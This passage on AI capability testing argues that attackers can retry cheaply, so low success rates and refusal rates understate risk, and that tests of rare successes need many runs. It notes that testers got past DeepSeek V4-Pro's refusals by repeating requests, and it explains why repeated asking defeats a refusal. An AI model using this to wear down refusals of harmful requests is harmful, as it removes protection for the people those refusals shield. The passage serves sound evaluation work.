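Suppose a strong model succeeds in 60% of runs at $85 each, and a weak one in 1% of runs at $1.19 each. The average cost per success is $142 for the strong model and $119 for the weak one. These success rates are invented, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on the range as several older closed models. Still, the example shows that a developer can't dismiss a 1% success rate if a failed run has no consequence beyond its price. An attacker with the weak model would need 100 runs on average for one success, and could make many of them at the same time.

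Retries can also overcome refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it refuses ten in a row only 35% of the time. A refusal rate measured on single requests therefore overstates the protection against someone who is willing to ask repeatedly.

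A developer can estimate how many attempts an attacker could make before running out of money or before defenders respond. That number is often larger than the number of runs in the test. An agent with a 1% success rate has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If all ten fail, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and an agent with that rate would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. Ten failed runs, such as Claude Opus 4.6's on the range, are therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task, though Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps gives some indication of how far it was from succeeding.

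A tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Those runs would cost about $25,000 at $85 each but only $356 at $1.19 each, so the models that attackers can retry most cheaply are also the cheapest to test thoroughly. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A tester looking for rare successes would have to set a strict precision target, because a series of failures can look stable long before it rules out a 1% success rate.
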